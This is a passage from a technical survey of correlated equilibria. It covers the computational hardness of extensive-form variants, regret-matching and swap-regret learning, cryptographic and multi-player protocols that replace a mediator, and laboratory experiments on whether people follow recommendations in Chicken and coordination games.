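If a coin toss decides which of the two matching profiles the mediator recommends, player 1 expects 1.5 from continuing. But if player 1 sees the whole plan before choosing whether to continue, they know the result of the toss. If the plan is to play "Stravinsky", continuing is worth only 1, so player 1 stops.

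The algorithm therefore uses a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium at each state, in which a player expects the same payoff whichever action the mediator recommends. Two examples are always recommending Bach to both players and the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3. Player 1 should continue in the first case and stop in the second, and the mediator's recommendations don't change that. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently, so players can't learn anything about one state's recommendations from another's.

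To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm tries a grid of possible payoffs for each player and solves a linear program for every combination. With a grid of 100 values, there are 10,000 combinations for two players and a trillion for six. This growth is hard to avoid if recommendations at different states have to be independent, because the problem is then PPAD-hard with many players even when the game lasts two rounds. With three players, it is PPAD-hard if the error has to be exponentially small. The method also requires every player to see the state, because otherwise it cannot solve each state separately.

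### The best EFCE

A two-player EFCE can be described without a probability for every pair of plans, because payoffs and obedience constraints depend only on how the mediator coordinates actions at information sets that can occur in the same play of the game. The number of joint probabilities needed is at most quadratic in the size of the tree. These probabilities must be consistent with each other. For example, if player 2 is told to play left with probability 1/2, the probabilities of "left" combined with each action at one of player 1's first information sets must add up to 1/2.

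Von Stengel and Forges proved that these sums are the only requirements in two-player games without chance moves, so a linear program of polynomial size finds the best EFCE. When chance moves are hidden, numbers can satisfy all the sums without coming from any distribution over plans. In the earlier game with two private coins, for example, the scheme where the players always win has each player hear "left" half the time whatever the coins show, so all the sums are right. A linear program that checked only the sums would give an average payoff of 1, although a mediator who draws plans without knowing the coins can achieve at most 3/4.

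Farina and Sandholm proved that the sums are enough in two-player games if both players see every chance move, as with dice or face-up cards. The best EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE can then be found in polynomial time. The same is true in some games with hidden chance moves. For example, suppose that only player 1 sees the result of a coin toss and player 2 has only one information set. The mediator can draw player 2's action first, and then draw player 1's action for each result of the toss, conditional on player 2's action.

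Finding the best EFCE is NP-hard if there are hidden chance moves or more than two players. Cheval and colleagues showed in their earlier paper that the problem is no harder than NP, because at least one best EFCE always has a short description that a computer can check. They also answered a question from von Stengel and Forges by proving that finding the best agent-form correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players and no chance moves.

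Computing an equilibrium is easier when the mediator listens to the players and remembers what they report. Zhang and Sandholm add the mediator to the game tree as another player and compute its best commitment with a linear program. The enlarged tree stays polynomial in size because it only has to cover cases in which at most one player has lied or disobeyed. The method works for communication equilibria, and for certification equilibria under the assumption that makes honest reports sufficient. For full-certification equilibria, the program is almost the same size as the original game. The method relies on the mediator's memory, since linear programs can find the best strategy for a player with perfect recall but not, in general, for one who forgets. An EFCE mediator has to advise one player after forgetting what it learned from another.

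### The best NFCE

Finding the best NFCE is much harder. Cheval and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard by building games that check logical formulas. One player, the assigner, has a plan that sets each variable to true or false. Chance then picks one of many checks, each of which looks at only one variable. The mediator gets 1 if the players pass and 0 if they fail. It doesn't know which check chance will pick, so it has to recommend plans that pass them all.

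In some checks, another player has to name a part of the formula that the assigner's values satisfy. To pass these checks every time, the mediator must recommend only assignments that make the formula true. Other checks use one guesser for each variable. For example, the guesser for the third variable has to repeat the assigner's values for the first two if asked, so the guesser's plan contains those values. In another check, the same guesser can either bet on the value of the third variable, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or decline and get 0. The mediator gets 1 only if the guesser declines.

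A guesser who sees the whole plan at the start knows the first two values when deciding whether to bet on the third. The guesser declines only if the third value is equally likely to be true or false given those two. To keep the guesser from betting on any variable, the mediator must use all assignments equally often, and so gets 1 on average only if every assignment makes the formula true. If some variables have no bet, the mediator may choose their values based on the earlier ones, and the game can express statements such as "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, the formula is true". Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete.

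With 30 variables that all have bets, the best NFCE needs more than a billion combinations of plans, so even listing them would take too long. An EFCE would avoid this problem, because a guesser deciding whether to bet would not yet have seen the advice for the other checks.

In 2026, Florian Horn strengthened the result to EXPTIME-hardness. The problem can be no harder than that, because writing out the full payoff table and solving the linear program takes exponential time. Unlike NP-hardness, EXPTIME-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, because some problems in EXPTIME provably need more than polynomial time. Horn's proof uses chance moves. Cheval and colleagues had claimed that their result also held without chance moves, but withdrew the claim in 2026 after finding a gap in the argument. Without chance moves, the problem is known to be NP-hard.

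In one-shot games, the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find, while the best Nash equilibrium is hard to find. In game trees with many players, finding the best Nash equilibrium is ∃ℝ-complete, so finding the best NFCE is harder unless ∃ℝ and EXPTIME are equal. The order reverses because independent players with perfect recall need only one probability for each action at each information set, so a Nash equilibrium has few unknowns even when there are many plans. An optimal NFCE may depend on which whole plans are played together. The reversal does not extend to EFCE, because finding the best one is only NP-complete.

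### Leaders

Signals make a leader's problem easier in many trees. Bošanský and colleagues compare a leader who commits to a probability for each of her actions with one who also sends the follower recommendations as play proceeds. In the games they study, both players see every earlier move:

| Game tree | Commitment without signals | Commitment with signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Players take turns, no chance moves** | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
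| **Players take turns, chance moves** | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| **Players sometimes move simultaneously** | NP-hard | Polynomial time |

When players take turns, the algorithm works back from the ends of the game tree and records, at each point, which pairs of payoffs the leader can bring about. Where she moves, she can randomise, so she can reach any weighted average of the pairs available after her actions. Where the follower moves, the algorithm first removes the pairs he would reject because another action guarantees him more. Without signals, he then takes one action, and the remaining pairs form separate pieces. With signals, she can pick his action at random and tell him what it is, so she can also reach every weighted average of pairs from different pieces, which makes the set of achievable payoffs convex.

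In the earlier example, the follower can leave and get 2. If he stays and goes left, the leader can give them any weighted average of (2, 1) and (0, 2), where her payoff is listed first. If he goes right, she can give them any weighted average of (0, 1) and (1, 3). Neither set of averages includes one that gives him at least 2 and her more than 1. But if she tosses a coin to choose between recommending left, with payoffs (2, 1), and recommending right, with payoffs (1, 3), their expected payoffs are (1.5, 2).

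Convexity matters most at chance moves. Suppose chance leads to one of 30 branches, and in each the leader can induce one of two pairs of payoffs. Without signals, she may have to compare 2³⁰ combinations to find the best one that still gives the follower enough to take part. This resembles the NP-hard knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. With signals, she can induce any point on the line segment between the two pairs in each branch, so the possible totals form a polygon with at most 60 corners. The algorithm can build this polygon one branch at a time. Its running time is proportional to the number of decision points times the number of end points.

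If players sometimes move simultaneously, a single linear program finds the leader's best commitment with signals. Her harshest response to disobedience doesn't depend on the rest of her plan, so the algorithm can compute all her threats first. The program then needs only the probability of reaching each point when the follower obeys, and the follower's payoff from there.

Without signals, the leader's exact optimum is hard to compute in turn-taking trees with chance moves. Bošanský and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within any chosen error of it, in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the inverse of the error. They leave open whether such an algorithm exists for games with simultaneous moves but no chance moves.

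They also leave open how hard it is to find the best commitment with signals when different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the game is a network instead of a tree. Rewriting such a game as a tree can make it exponentially larger. An earlier version of their paper stated that the problem was NP-hard, but the proof contained an error.

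## Correlation without a mediator

A mediator computes a distribution, draws from it and sends private recommendations. Players who meet repeatedly can correlate their actions without one, because each can react to a history that all of them have seen, and players who meet only once can sometimes do so by talking to each other.

### Regret and the average of past play

Suppose the players repeat a one-shot game for T rounds. Let aₜ be player i's action in round t and sₜ the combination the others played. A swap rule φ names a replacement φ(a) for every action a. Player i's swap regret is the largest value, over all swap rules, of

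(1/T) × Σ [uᵢ(φ(aₜ), sₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, sₜ)],

where the sum runs over the rounds. Ordinary regret allows only the rules that replace every action with the same fixed action.

Let p(a, s) be the fraction of rounds in which player i played a and the others played s. Grouping the rounds by profile turns the expression into

Σ p(a, s) × [uᵢ(φ(a), s) − uᵢ(a, s)].

This is what player i would gain on average by applying φ to the recommendations of a mediator who drew from p. So if every player's swap regret is at most ε, p is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. As ε shrinks to zero, p approaches the set of correlated equilibria, because any limit of such distributions satisfies every obedience constraint exactly. The same argument with fixed replacements shows that p approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria as ordinary regret shrinks to zero. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often say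 software agents trained against each other by no-regret methods reach correlated equilibria, when the guarantee covers only the coarse ones.

Even if the players randomise independently in every round, their average play can be correlated, because their probabilities change from round to round in response to the same history.

### Regret matching

In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and what everybody has played so far. Suppose a player has just played a. For every other action b, the player adds up how much more they would have earned by playing b instead in all the past rounds in which they played a, and divides the total by the number of rounds so far. If this average is positive, the player switches to b with a probability equal to the average divided by a constant μ. Otherwise the player does not switch to b. The constant μ has to be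 large enough to leave some chance of repeating a.

Here is a possible start in Chicken, with μ = 4 and a crash in the first round:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's chance of switching | Player 2's chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go | Go | 2/4 = 1/2 | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| 2 | Swerve | Go | 0 | 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 |
| 3 | Swerve | Go | 0 | 0 |

Each driver would have gained 2 by swerving instead of crashing, so each switches with probability 1/2 in round 2. Suppose that only player 1 does. Player 1 would have lost 2 by going in round 2, and so has no reason to switch back. Player 2, who has gone twice, would have gained 2 by swerving in round 1 and lost 1 by swerving in round 2, an average gain of 1/2 per round. If player 2 goes again anyway, the total gain from swerving falls to zero, and neither driver ever switches again.

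Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players follow this procedure, the distribution of past play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. This version doesn't protect a player whose opponents do something else. That protection requires a method that keeps the player's swap regret low against any sequence of opponents' moves.

### From ordinary regret to swap regret

No deterministic method can guarantee even low ordinary regret, because an opponent who can predict the next action can give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least 1/2 per round on average. Randomised methods such as exponential weights can guarantee low expected regret. Exponential weights gives each action a weight that grows by a constant factor with every unit of payoff the action would have earned,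 and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret after T rounds is at most 2√(ln k / T).

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any method of this kind into one with low swap regret. The learner runs k copies, one for each action. In every round, copy a proposes a mixed strategy qₐ. The learner then plays a mixture x that satisfies

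x(b) = Σ x(a) × qₐ(b) for every action b,

where the sum runs over a. These are the equations that the mediator solved in Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof. If the copy for swerving proposes going with probability 1/4 and the copy for going proposes swerving with probability 1/2, the learner swerves with probability 2/3.

The learner then multiplies the round's payoffs by x(a) and reports them to copy a. If copy a has low regret, its proposals earned almost as much on these scaled payoffs as any single replacement φ(a) would have. Summing these guarantees over all copies bounds the gain from the whole rule φ. By the equations, playing x earns the same total as the copies' proposals, so the learner's swap regret is at most k times the regret bound for one copy.

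The learner does not need to see the payoffs that other actions would have given. If player 1 goes with probability 1/4 and gets 7, player 1 can record 7 ÷ 1/4 = 28 for going and 0 for swerving. These records are individually wrong but correct on average. The learner also has to try every action now and then, because a very small probability would make the records vary widely.

### What repeated play leaves open

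The theorems guarantee that the players end up in the set, but not where in it. In the run above, player 2 gets 7 and player 1 gets 2 in every later round. If player 2 had switched after the crash instead, the payoffs would have been reversed. Nothing steers the players towards the equilibrium that gives each of them 5.25.

The guarantee also covers only the average of play. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a version of paper-scissors-rock in which a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and a draw is worth −6 to both players. If the players take turns switching to their best reply, they cycle forever through the six profiles without a draw, in a fixed order. The average of play is a correlated equilibrium, yet in every round an observer can predict the next move with certainty. To use the average in a single later game, the players would need a mediator to pick a past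 round at random and tell each of them privately their own move in it.

### How fast swap regret can fall

Learners used to need far more rounds to reach low swap regret than low ordinary regret. With 1,000 actions, exponential weights brings ordinary regret below 0.01 in about 276,000 rounds, while the best version of Blum and Mansour's method needs about 276 million to do the same for swap regret. This is because, with k actions, the number of rounds grows in proportion to k ln k for their method and ln k for exponential weights. Blum and Mansour asked in 2007 whether a learner could reach low swap regret in fewer rounds.

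*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a method that reaches swap regret ε in (log k/ε)^O(1/ε) rounds, which is polynomial in log k for fixed ε. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) independently gives nearly the same method.

The method runs several copies of exponential weights at different speeds and plays the average of their proposals. Copy 1 updates daily and restarts every H days, copy 2 updates every H days and restarts every H² days, and so on. Let B₀ be the payoff from choosing the best action separately for each day, B₁ the payoff from choosing it separately for each block of H days, and B₂ the same for each block of H² days. Copy 2 earns nearly B₂. Its proposal is constant within each block of H days, so no swap rule could raise its payoff above B₁, and its swap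 regret is at most about B₁ − B₂. Averaging these bounds over K copies gives (B₀ − Bₖ)/K, where Bₖ belongs to the slowest copy, and this is at most 1/K per round. About 2/ε copies are enough for swap regret of ε per round, because this average is then at most about ε/2 and the exponential weights errors account for the rest.

The drawback is that the slowest copy needs many rounds. For 1,000 actions and ε = 1/8, Peng and Rubinstein's proof requires about 10⁶¹ rounds, while Blum and Mansour's method needs fewer than two million. Going by these two bounds, the new method needs fewer rounds only above roughly 10⁸⁰ actions. No payoff table is that large, but a player who has 266 information sets in a game tree, with two actions at each, has that many plans. The result therefore matters mainly for approximate NFCE.

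Both papers prove that the number of rounds must either be at least close to k/ε² or grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε. Their fast rates are for regret measured on the learner's mixed strategies. If regret is instead measured on the actions the learner draws, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to k.

The learning method also lets two players who each know only their own payoffs find an approximate correlated equilibrium with little communication. For fixed ε, the number of bits they exchange grows like a power of log k, whereas finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes close to k² bits. One player runs the method and sends a small sample of actions from each day's mixed strategy, and the other answers with a best reply to the sample.

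No method for game trees can guarantee a number of rounds polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/ε. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues proved this in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), and Anagnostides and colleagues included the full proof in their paper of November 2026. In a tree with d end points, a learner may need a number of rounds exponential in the smaller of d^(1/14) and ε^(−1/6), however much computing power it has.

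In the hard tree, the learner picks a room, the environment picks one of n questions, and the learner answers yes or no. A plan fixes an answer to every question, so each room has 2ⁿ plans although the tree is small. The opponent draws random plans in advance and, over time, rewards the learner for matching one after another. Two random plans agree on about half the answers, so the learner has almost no chance of playing something close to a plan before the opponent uses it. The tree therefore behaves like a table with an exponential number of unrelated actions.

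For a tree with a million end points, d^(1/14) is only about 2.7, so the theorem shows how the lower bound grows but gives no useful minimum for trees of that size. It also applies only to learning and leaves open whether another algorithm could compute an NFCE quickly.

Learners can avoid the obstacle by minimising linear swap regret, a weaker goal that covers only linear replacement rules and leads to linear correlated equilibria. The only earlier efficient method for general convex strategy sets needed on the order of d⁸/ε² rounds, where d is the dimension of the set. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) cuts this by a factor of d⁵.

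### A leader who faces a learner

When only one of two players learns, the other can act as a leader without announcing her strategy. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that she can get arbitrarily close to her leadership payoff against every learner with vanishing ordinary regret, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions. She plays one mixed strategy in every round, chosen so that the reply she wants is strictly best, and waits for the learner to find that reply.

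In the first leadership game, suppose player 1 always plays U with probability 0.49. Player 2 then loses 0.02 on average each time he plays L instead of R. If he uses exponential weights, his total expected regret over a million rounds is at most about 1,665, so he plays L in at most about 83,000 of them in expectation. Player 1's expected average payoff is at least 2.32, and over 100 million rounds it is at least 2.47. If she played U with probability closer to one half, she would earn more once he had learned to play R, but he would lose less from each mistake and so learn more slowly.

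The leader cannot get more than her leadership payoff if the learner's swap regret vanishes, if he has only two actions (since low ordinary regret then implies low swap regret), or if the game is zero-sum. The earlier example in which a leader earned 0.9 per round instead of 0 needed a learner with three actions. Her strategy there works against a whole family of standard methods, including exponential weights, that nearly always play whichever action has the best total so far. Deng and colleagues treat those totals as the coordinates of a point, and show that exploiting such a learner optimally amounts to steering the point through regions where he plays different actions. They left open how to compute the best route.

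A player who is safe from exploitation while learning may still do better by leading. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) proves that in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would gain by switching to the leader's strategy. The inspection game has a single correlated equilibrium, the mixed Nash equilibrium, so two such learners approach it and the inspector's average payoff approaches −2. If the inspector inspects with probability 0.11 in every round, the inspectee learns to comply, and the inspector's average payoff approaches −0.11.

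The leader's guarantee weakens when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two learners in which she gets strictly less than she would if they answered her commitment with a Nash equilibrium. The learners' average play may be correlated, as when two raiders learn to go to the same gate. The paper proves that she can still secure what she would get if they answered with a correlated equilibrium.

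### Followers who forecast

A follower may also predict what the leader will do and respond to the prediction. His forecasts are calibrated if the probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, the inspector inspected in about 30% of the rounds for which the follower forecast a 30% chance of inspection. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that if all players respond optimally to calibrated forecasts of one another, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

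*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies the case where only the follower forecasts. It proves that the leader's long-run average payoff cannot exceed her leadership payoff, and that she can reach it even if she does not know the follower's payoffs at the start. The upper limit follows from the same argument as for swap regret, except that rounds are grouped by the follower's forecast instead of his action.

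Full calibration requires checking every possible forecast. If the leader has ten actions and the follower forecasts their probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 of them. Haghtalab and colleagues instead group the rounds only by the follower's best reply to the forecast, so there are no more groups than the follower has actions. Calibration within these groups is a weaker requirement, but it still gives the follower vanishing swap regret.

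Researchers had proposed several versions of swap regret for games with private information or several moves, but none was known to be both efficiently achievable and enough to protect a learner from exploitation. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that is both, called profile swap regret. Roughly, it is low when average play is close to what could result from a leader committing to strategies and the learner replying optimally. A learner is safe from exploitation exactly when its profile swap regret vanishes. Unlike in one-shot games, the outcomes that such learners can reach differ from those that a mediator can implement.

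### Four players and a private conversation

Players who meet only once have no history to learn from, but they may be able to talk first. Two players who hear every message they exchange can reach only averages of Nash outcomes, as with a public coin. To do better, each must learn something the other does not know, and other players can help.

Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that with four or more players, private conversations can replace the mediator for any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities. The following protocol along those lines implements the equilibrium of Chicken that gives probability 1/3 to each profile without a crash. Players 3 and 4 are bystanders with bets on the outcome. Player 3's bet pays if only player 1 goes, and player 4's pays if only player 2 goes, so neither should choose the outcome alone. All messages are written notes that nobody can forge.

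1. Players 3 and 4 put the three profiles in a random order. Each hands the other a number from 1 to 6 at the same moment, and the remainder when they divide the sum by 6 selects one of the six orders.
2. Players 1 and 2 pick a position in the list in the same way, using numbers from 1 to 3. They do not tell players 3 and 4.
3. Players 3 and 4 each send player 1 a note listing player 1's actions in the agreed order, and send player 2 a note listing player 2's actions.
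4. Each driver reads the action at the chosen position and plays it.

Suppose the order is "only player 1 goes", "both swerve", "only player 2 goes", and the position is 2. Player 1's notes read "go, swerve, swerve", so player 1 swerves. Player 1 cannot tell whether the chosen profile is "both swerve" or "only player 2 goes", and thinks the two equally likely. Player 1 would believe the same after a mediator's recommendation to swerve. The bystanders know the order but not the position, so they learn nothing about the outcome.

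Nobody gains by cheating alone. The bystanders cannot bias the position, and the drivers cannot bias the order. If player 3 sends a false list, it will not match player 4's, and player 1 can demand that everyone reveal their notes, including the numbers from the first step, which show who lied. The drivers then play the pure equilibrium that is worse for the liar. This threat is credible because neither driver gains by departing from that equilibrium.

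Two players who cheat together can beat the protocol. If player 3 shows player 1 the whole list, player 1 can go whenever both drivers were supposed to swerve. Player 1's payoff then rises to 7, and player 3 wins the bet.

Forges showed in 1990 that in games with private information, conversation among four or more players can achieve as much as a mediator who collects reports. In other games, punishing a liar may hurt the players who have to do it. Dino Gerardi proved in 2004 that with five or more players, conversation can reproduce every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities without relying on threats that nobody would carry out. A fifth player helps because a player who receives three copies of a message can follow the majority, so one lie does no harm and needs no punishment. Elchanan Ben-Porath obtained similar results with three players for outcomes that everyone prefers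 to some Nash equilibrium, which then serves as the punishment.

### Two players and encryption

In 2000 Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed that two players can correlate their moves without helpers if neither has enough computing power to break a code. Their protocol needs an encryption scheme in which anybody can encrypt a number but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Anybody must also be able to add a number to an encrypted one without decrypting it, and the result must look like a fresh encryption. In Chicken, 0 can stand for swerving and 1 for going, with addition defined so that 1 + 1 = 0.

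1. Player 1 creates a key, shuffles the three profiles, encrypts both actions in each and sends the list to player 2.
2. Player 2 picks a row at random. She adds 0 to player 1's encrypted action, which only disguises it, and adds a secret random digit to her own. She sends both back.
3. Player 1 decrypts the first and learns his recommendation. Decrypting the second gives player 2's action plus her secret digit, which tells him nothing. He sends her this number.
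4. Player 2 subtracts her digit and learns her recommendation.

Player 2 cannot read the list, and player 1 cannot tell which row she picked. To prevent cheating, each player also proves to the other that they followed the steps, using zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing else. The outcome is only an approximate equilibrium, because a player has a negligible chance of guessing the key.

Player 1 learns his recommendation in the third step, before player 2 learns hers, and he could stop there. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin deter this by having player 2 threaten to play the strategy that minimizes his best possible payoff. He never gains by stopping, whatever he has heard, because obeying gives him at least as much as his best reply to her recommended play, and his best reply to any strategy of hers gives him at least that minimum. In Chicken, if he stopped, player 2 would go and he would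 get at most 2. If he continues, he expects 4 if he heard "swerve" and 7 if he heard "go".

Player 2 would want to carry out this threat, since going earns her 7 if he then swerves. In other games, punishing him may hurt her more than it hurts him, and if he expects her to relent, he will stop whenever he dislikes what he hears. Pavel Hubáček, Jesper Buus Nielsen and Alon Rosen proved in 2013 that for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without such empty threats.

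## Experiments with people and with software agents

In theory, players obey a recommendation whenever they cannot expect to gain by disobeying. Real people may misjudge the odds, doubt that others will obey, or care about others' payoffs, so economists have tested correlated equilibrium in the laboratory. Typically, a computer acts as the mediator, and the instructions describe the distribution it draws recommendations from.

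### Private recommendations in Chicken

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used a version of Chicken that pays 39 each if both players swerve and 3 each if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 48 and the other gets 9. The computer recommended that both swerve with probability 1/4. Otherwise it recommended that one go and the other swerve, with probability 3/8 for each player being the one told to go. If both follow the recommendations, each expects 31.125, more than the 28.5 from a public coin flip that decides who goes.

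*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports that subjects followed roughly 80% of the recommendations. They earned less than the correlated equilibrium payoff but well above the mixed Nash equilibrium payoff. The test was demanding because the distribution of recommendations has the highest total payoff of any correlated equilibrium of the game, which leaves a player told to swerve indifferent, with an expected payoff of 21 from either action. Any suspicion that a partner told to go might swerve therefore makes going the better choice.

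Duffy and Feltovich then varied the recommendations. In their game of Chicken, each player gets 7 if both swerve and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player goes with probability 2/5 and expects 5.4. The 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh, each played 40 rounds with changing partners, 20 with recommendations and 20 without. The instructions gave the distribution of recommendations, stated that following them was optional, and labeled the actions X and Y. Each subject received $1 per point for two rounds drawn at random, plus a $5 fee.

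Each subject saw only one of four kinds of recommendation. The "by chance" column shows how often a subject who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed Nash equilibrium would have matched them.

| Recommendations | Both swerve | Only one goes | Both go | Payoff if all obey | Followed | By chance | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
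| **Nash** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| **Bad** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| **Very good** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.8 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The first three are correlated equilibria. The "very good" recommendations are not, because a player told to swerve expects 8 from going and only 6.56 from swerving. Subjects seem to have learned this with experience. In the last five rounds they followed only 51% of the very good recommendations, while the rate for the good ones rose to 76%. This change is also evidence that they were not following the recommendations merely to please the experimenters.

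Following the bad recommendations is also an equilibrium, but subjects followed them only slightly more often than chance. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow recommendations only if these come from a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the available Nash equilibria. But the incentive to follow the bad recommendations is also weak. Even if everybody else obeys, a player told to go expects 6 from going and 5.67 from swerving. At the rates of obedience in the experiment, that player's partner went about 40% of the time, and at 40% the two actions have the same expected payoff. A few disobedient subjects were enough to remove the reason for others to obey, so low payoffs may not be the only reason subjects disobeyed.

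None of the recommendations raised payoffs much. Subjects earned 5.39 per round without any, and the differences between the four treatments were not statistically significant. Even with good recommendations, 14% of rounds ended with both players going, which the computer never recommended. The equilibrium would have given each player less than one point more than the mixed Nash equilibrium, and occasional disobedience cancelled most of that gain.

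### Why people disobey

People disobey recommendations partly because they distrust the other players. When Cason and Sharma had subjects play against a computer program that always followed its recommendations, the subjects played the correlated equilibrium. This result could also have reflected social preferences, since people may not mind earning 48 when a program earns 9. In a further treatment, another person therefore received the program's earnings, and subjects still played the equilibrium. Cason and Sharma infer that people disobey recommendations when playing with other people mainly because they are unsure what those people expect and will do.

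In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, the Nash recommendations always tell one player to go and the other to swerve, so each player knows what the other was told. Subjects told to swerve obeyed 78% of the time, but those told to go obeyed only 57% of the time, although they stood to get the 9. Distrust does not easily explain this. Against a partner who swerves 78% of the time, going earns an average of 9 × 0.78, or about 7.0, and swerving earns about 6.1. A player told to go would expect to do better by disobeying only if they thought the partner would swerve less than 60% of the time.

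Some may have been that pessimistic, or so averse to a payoff of 0 that they preferred a safe 3 or 7. Others may have disliked the inequality. If the partner swerves, a player who swerves instead of going gives up 2 and raises the partner's payoff by 4, which leaves both with 7. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal reported in 2018 that recommendations become less effective when the resulting payoffs are more unequal. This is compatible with Cason and Sharma's robot treatments, in which people accepted an unequal outcome when they were sure of the other side's move.

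In all of these studies, people followed recommendations more often than chance but far from always, and less often when obeying was against their interest or when another equilibrium had higher payoffs. The experiments created conditions that a mediator outside the laboratory would have to establish. The subjects knew the distribution, the payoffs and that everybody had heard the same instructions, and they had no reason to think that the computer was lying or favoured one side. Each player had two actions. A driver who gets a route from a navigation service knows neither how the service chose it nor what it told other drivers. Drivers could obey less often than the subjects did, or more often if they never consider the alternatives.

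### Signals that need interpreting

Replacing a device's signals with recommended actions doesn't change which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2016) tested whether the change matters to people. In its game, two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 3. If both choose Y, the payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, both get 0.

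At the start of each round, a computer publicly announced one of two messages with equal probability. For some subjects the messages were "X" and "Y", and for others they were the symbols "@" and "#". A third set of subjects saw no messages. The 214 subjects, students in Hong Kong, played 60 rounds, either with a partner drawn at random each round from a small group or with the same partner throughout. The table gives the share of rounds in which the two players chose the same action:

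| | Announces X or Y | Announces @ or # | No device |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New partner each round** | 91% | 58% | 55% |
| **Same partner throughout** | 86% | 92% | 87% |

When partners changed, the symbols barely helped. In the last ten rounds, groups that saw "X" or "Y" coordinated 99% of the time, and groups that saw symbols did so 67% of the time. Before symbols can help, players have to agree on what they mean, which is a second coordination problem. Only one group in nine solved it completely by the end. Duffy and colleagues review earlier market experiments in which traders likewise ignored a random public signal unless it was clearly linked to what to do.

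Some groups without a device settled on a single outcome. One group reached X in 84% of rounds and never coordinated on Y. Coordinating on X avoids the payoffs of zero, but it always gives 9 to players in one role and 3 to those in the other. With the announcements, players in both roles could get 9 some of the time.

These announcements were public, like the coin toss in Chicken, so players knew what their partners had heard. This makes the failure of the symbols more striking, but it also means the high rates for "X" and "Y" do not carry over to private recommendations, where the best distributions rely on players being uncertain.

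### Coordination without a device

Fixed partners coordinated about equally well with and without a device. Many of them simply took turns, choosing X in one round and Y in the next. Taking turns gives each player 6 per round, the same as following the announcements, but without any randomness. Their shared history replaced the signal, as it does for the learning players in the last section, although taking turns requires more foresight than responding to regret.

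Subjects with neither a signal nor a shared history did not correlate their choices. Duffy and Feltovich divided the rounds without recommendations into 64 blocks of five rounds and tested whether partners' choices were related within each block. The relation was significant in four blocks, about as many as chance would produce. On average, subjects came close to the mixed Nash equilibrium. Both players swerved in 34% of rounds and both went in 16%, against predictions of 36% and 16%.

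Private conversation can substitute for the missing signal. In a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders, which Duffy and Feltovich describe, two players with identical payoffs faced a third in a game much like that of the guard and the two raiders. Each chose heads or tails, and the pair won only if they both matched the third player's choice. Before playing, each player could message one or both of the others. The pair's choices were highly correlated. The results fit Nash equilibrium poorly and best fit a correlated equilibrium that no group of players could improve on by agreeing among themselves.

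Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) tested the learning theory more directly. They note that most earlier work relied on an external device or on communication. Their subjects played two games, one of them Chicken, without either, and they compared play averaged over time with the predictions of regret-based learning. They asked whether this average looks like independent choice and, if not, whether it comes close to a correlated equilibrium that is both efficient and fair, which the theory does not guarantee.

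### Drivers, airlines and patrols

Engineers use correlated equilibrium to coordinate vehicles, or the companies that run them, when nobody can give orders. The usual picture is a traffic light. Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), in *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, illustrate it with two drivers at a crossing, whose costs are as follows:

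| | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 5, 5 | −1, 1 |
| **Stop** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The light works like the public coin in Chicken. It signals one driver to go and the other to stop, and each driver is equally likely to get the go signal. A driver's payoff would fall by 2 if they stopped on a go signal and by 4 if they went on a stop signal.

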